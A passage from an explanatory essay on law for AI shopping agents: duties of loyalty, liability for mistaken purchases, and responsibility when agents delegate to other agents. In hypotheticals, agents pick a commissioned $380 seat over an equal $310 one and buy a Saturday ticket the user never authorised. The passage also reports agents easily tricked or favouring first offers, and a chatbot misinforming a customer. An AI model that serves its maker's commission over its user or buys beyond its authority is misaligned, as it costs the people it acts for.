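An agent can also serve its user badly without being paid to. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) simulated a market in which agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that offering better quality did. A seller who knew this could win customers from better rivals by answering first, the sort of trick Lanier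 expected from counter-agent agencies.

### Proposals for a duty of loyalty

The law has long dealt with conflicts of this kind among people. A human agent must act for the principal's benefit and may not take a secret commission from the other side. If a travel agent does so, the customer can usually claim the commission. But the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so a program can't owe anyone this duty. PISA's lawyers likewise concluded that a software agent can't be liable for breaking privacy law, because it is not a legal person. The duties in both cases therefore have to fall on a company or a person.

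In 2016 the law professor Jack Balkin argued that some companies that collect personal data should count as "information fiduciaries", with obligations like those of doctors and lawyers. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a broader rule in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), under which a company that people trust with their data and online experiences could not use that data, or design its products, in ways that conflict with those people's best interests.

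Suppose the Boston agent's maker earns a $30 commission whenever it sells a certain airline's $380 seat, and the agent passes over an equally good seat at $310. Under a strict duty of loyalty, the maker would have to let the agent choose the cheaper seat. If it didn't, a court could make it repay the $70 difference or give up the commission. A milder duty would allow the commission if the company disclosed it and the traveller agreed. Given the PISA tests, that version would probably do little, because a traveller who takes every pop-up for an advertisement will not learn about the commission from one.

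Lina Khan and David Pozen (2019) doubted that a company funded by advertising could serve its users loyally, since its directors already have to answer to shareholders who want more advertising revenue. They also feared that the word "fiduciary" would make such companies look more trustworthy than they are. The conflict is real, but doctors and investment advisers also work for profit, and the law still forbids them to do certain things to their patients or clients. A ban on secret commissions would be much easier to enforce than a general instruction to put users first.

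A duty of loyalty would also help customers get evidence, because someone who sues for breach of a legal duty can ask a court to order the company to produce its contracts with airlines and the agent's instructions. The duty would help less with agents like those in Microsoft's market, which took the first offer because they were bad at comparing offers. A customer harmed in that way would have to argue that the agent's maker had been careless.

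### Who pays for a mistaken purchase

Maes told *Wired* in 1995 that "people will question who is responsible for the actions of an agent," in a passage preserved by Elon University. One of her examples was an agent that buys something its user doesn't want. The journalist Reece Rogers called her 30 years later for *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?* Maes was still optimistic about agents but thought "extremely naive" engineers paid too little attention to the people who use agents. She said agents were still easy to trick and users trusted their answers when they shouldn't.

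Suppose the traveller clearly asks for a flight on Friday, but the agent buys a non-refundable $380 ticket for Saturday, and the traveller notices too late to cancel it without charge. Lawyers had at least three answers to this problem before language-model agents existed.

The first is in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that every US state except New York has adopted. Under the act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. The drafters' comments treat such an agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. The traveller therefore has a contract with the airline and pays the $380.

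The Act does let people cancel some mistaken transactions. Someone who orders 11 books instead of one from a shop's program can cancel if the program offered no chance to correct the error, provided the buyer reports it promptly and gets no benefit from the books. But this rule covers errors a person makes when dealing with the other side's program. Here the traveller's agent made the mistake, so the Act leaves the matter to the airline's terms and the ordinary law of mistake, which seldom helps if the other side had no reason to notice the mistake. The drafters foresaw that agents might one day act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the law.

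Curtis Karnow, a technology lawyer, had already argued in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996) that courts would struggle with such programs, because judges usually ask whether a harm was a foreseeable result of what somebody did. When programs by many makers interact, they may cause harm that nobody could foresee or trace to a single program. Karnow proposed a "Turing Registry", which would test agents and certify them for a premium that rose with the risk. If a certified agent was involved in harm, the registry would pay regardless of fault.

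Karnow was thinking of much larger failures, such as one in air traffic control. If his registry did cover the Saturday ticket, it would refund the $380 from the developers' premiums, and all the agents' customers would share the cost through higher prices. The registry would still need a reliable record of the order, because a traveller who had changed their mind about Friday could blame the agent.

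The philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White took a third approach in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). They argued that the law could treat a program as its user's agent, much as it treats an employee who places orders, without treating the program as a person in other respects. Whether a deal binds the user would then depend mainly on what the agent had authority to do. The user, as the principal, would have to honour a deal that they authorised or led the other side to believe they had authorised.

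Who bears the loss for the Saturday ticket depends on what the airline knew. If the agent presented a signed mandate for a Friday ticket, the airline could see that the agent had no authority to buy a Saturday seat, so it should return the money. If the airline saw only an ordinary order with a valid card, it could reasonably assume that the traveller wanted the ticket, and the traveller would pay. A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the other side, but a program has no money of its own, so whoever bears the loss would have to try to recover it from the program's maker.

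This approach is fairer than treating the agent purely as a tool, because the loss falls on a seller who ignored a limit it could see. It also gives sellers a reason to check mandates. It doesn't help the traveller if the order was unclear, since the airline can't be expected to know what the traveller meant by "Friday".

### Claims against the companies behind agents

Companies have tried to blame their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard a claim from Jake Moffatt, who had been misinformed by Air Canada's chatbot about fares for bereaved relatives. According to the tribunal, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt.

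California has since put a similar principle into law with AB 316, in force since January 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. If the traveller sues the agent's maker for the $380, the maker can't defend itself by saying that the agent chose Saturday by itself. But the maker can still dispute that it caused the loss or could have foreseen it, so the difficulty that worried Karnow remains. The maker may also have limited its liability in terms that the traveller accepted without reading.

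The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market from December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was at fault. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the traveller couldn't use it to recover a wasted fare.

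In the United States, the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Such a rule might help an airline if a faulty agent reserved 100 seats and left them empty. It would offer less to the traveller, who is the developer's customer and so may not count as a third party.

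### When agents hire other agents

These rules are harder to apply when an agent passes part of its job to another company's agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a framework for such cases. Suppose the traveller's assistant, A, hires a trip planner, B, which hires a hotel-booking agent, C, and C books a $600 room for the wrong week. A can't hold C liable because they have no contract, so A claims against B, and B claims against C. B can't excuse itself by blaming C.

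Checks follow the same route. B verifies C's work and obtains a signed statement about it, which B passes to A with its own results. A then checks B's work and whether B checked C's properly. A doesn't have to inspect C directly, which may be impossible if B keeps its supplier secret.

Tomašev and colleagues write about agents being liable, but in practice the companies that run them would have to pay. Whether each claim in the chain is paid therefore depends on the companies' contracts and finances. If C's contract limits compensation to $100, B's company must cover the other $500. If B's company is bankrupt, the loss passes to A's company or to the traveller, neither of whom chose C.

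Each agent would put up a deposit, as in the reputation system that Chishti and colleagues proposed. The customer would have a fixed period in which to challenge the work, and a panel of people or AI agents would settle disputes that software couldn't. An error found after this period would lower the agent's reputation, but the agent would keep its deposit. This is awkward for travel, because a guest may not discover a wrong booking until they arrive at the hotel, months after the period has ended.

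In a long chain, nobody may end up answerable for the result. To prevent this, Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask its human principal for fresh authority. A's company could, for example, guarantee the whole Boston trip and charge for the risk, so the traveller would have one company to claim from. But careful checking and guarantees cost money, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a luxury. They want a minimum level of reliability for every user.

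It is cheaper for A's company to ask the traveller for approval. Frequent requests lead people to approve without thinking, so Tomašev and colleagues would ask only about uncertain or important decisions. They also warn against what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which a person has little control over a system but takes the blame when it fails. A traveller who taps "approve" on an itinerary assembled by a dozen agents may be in that position. The tap gives A's company a record of consent, even if the screen never showed the hotel dates.
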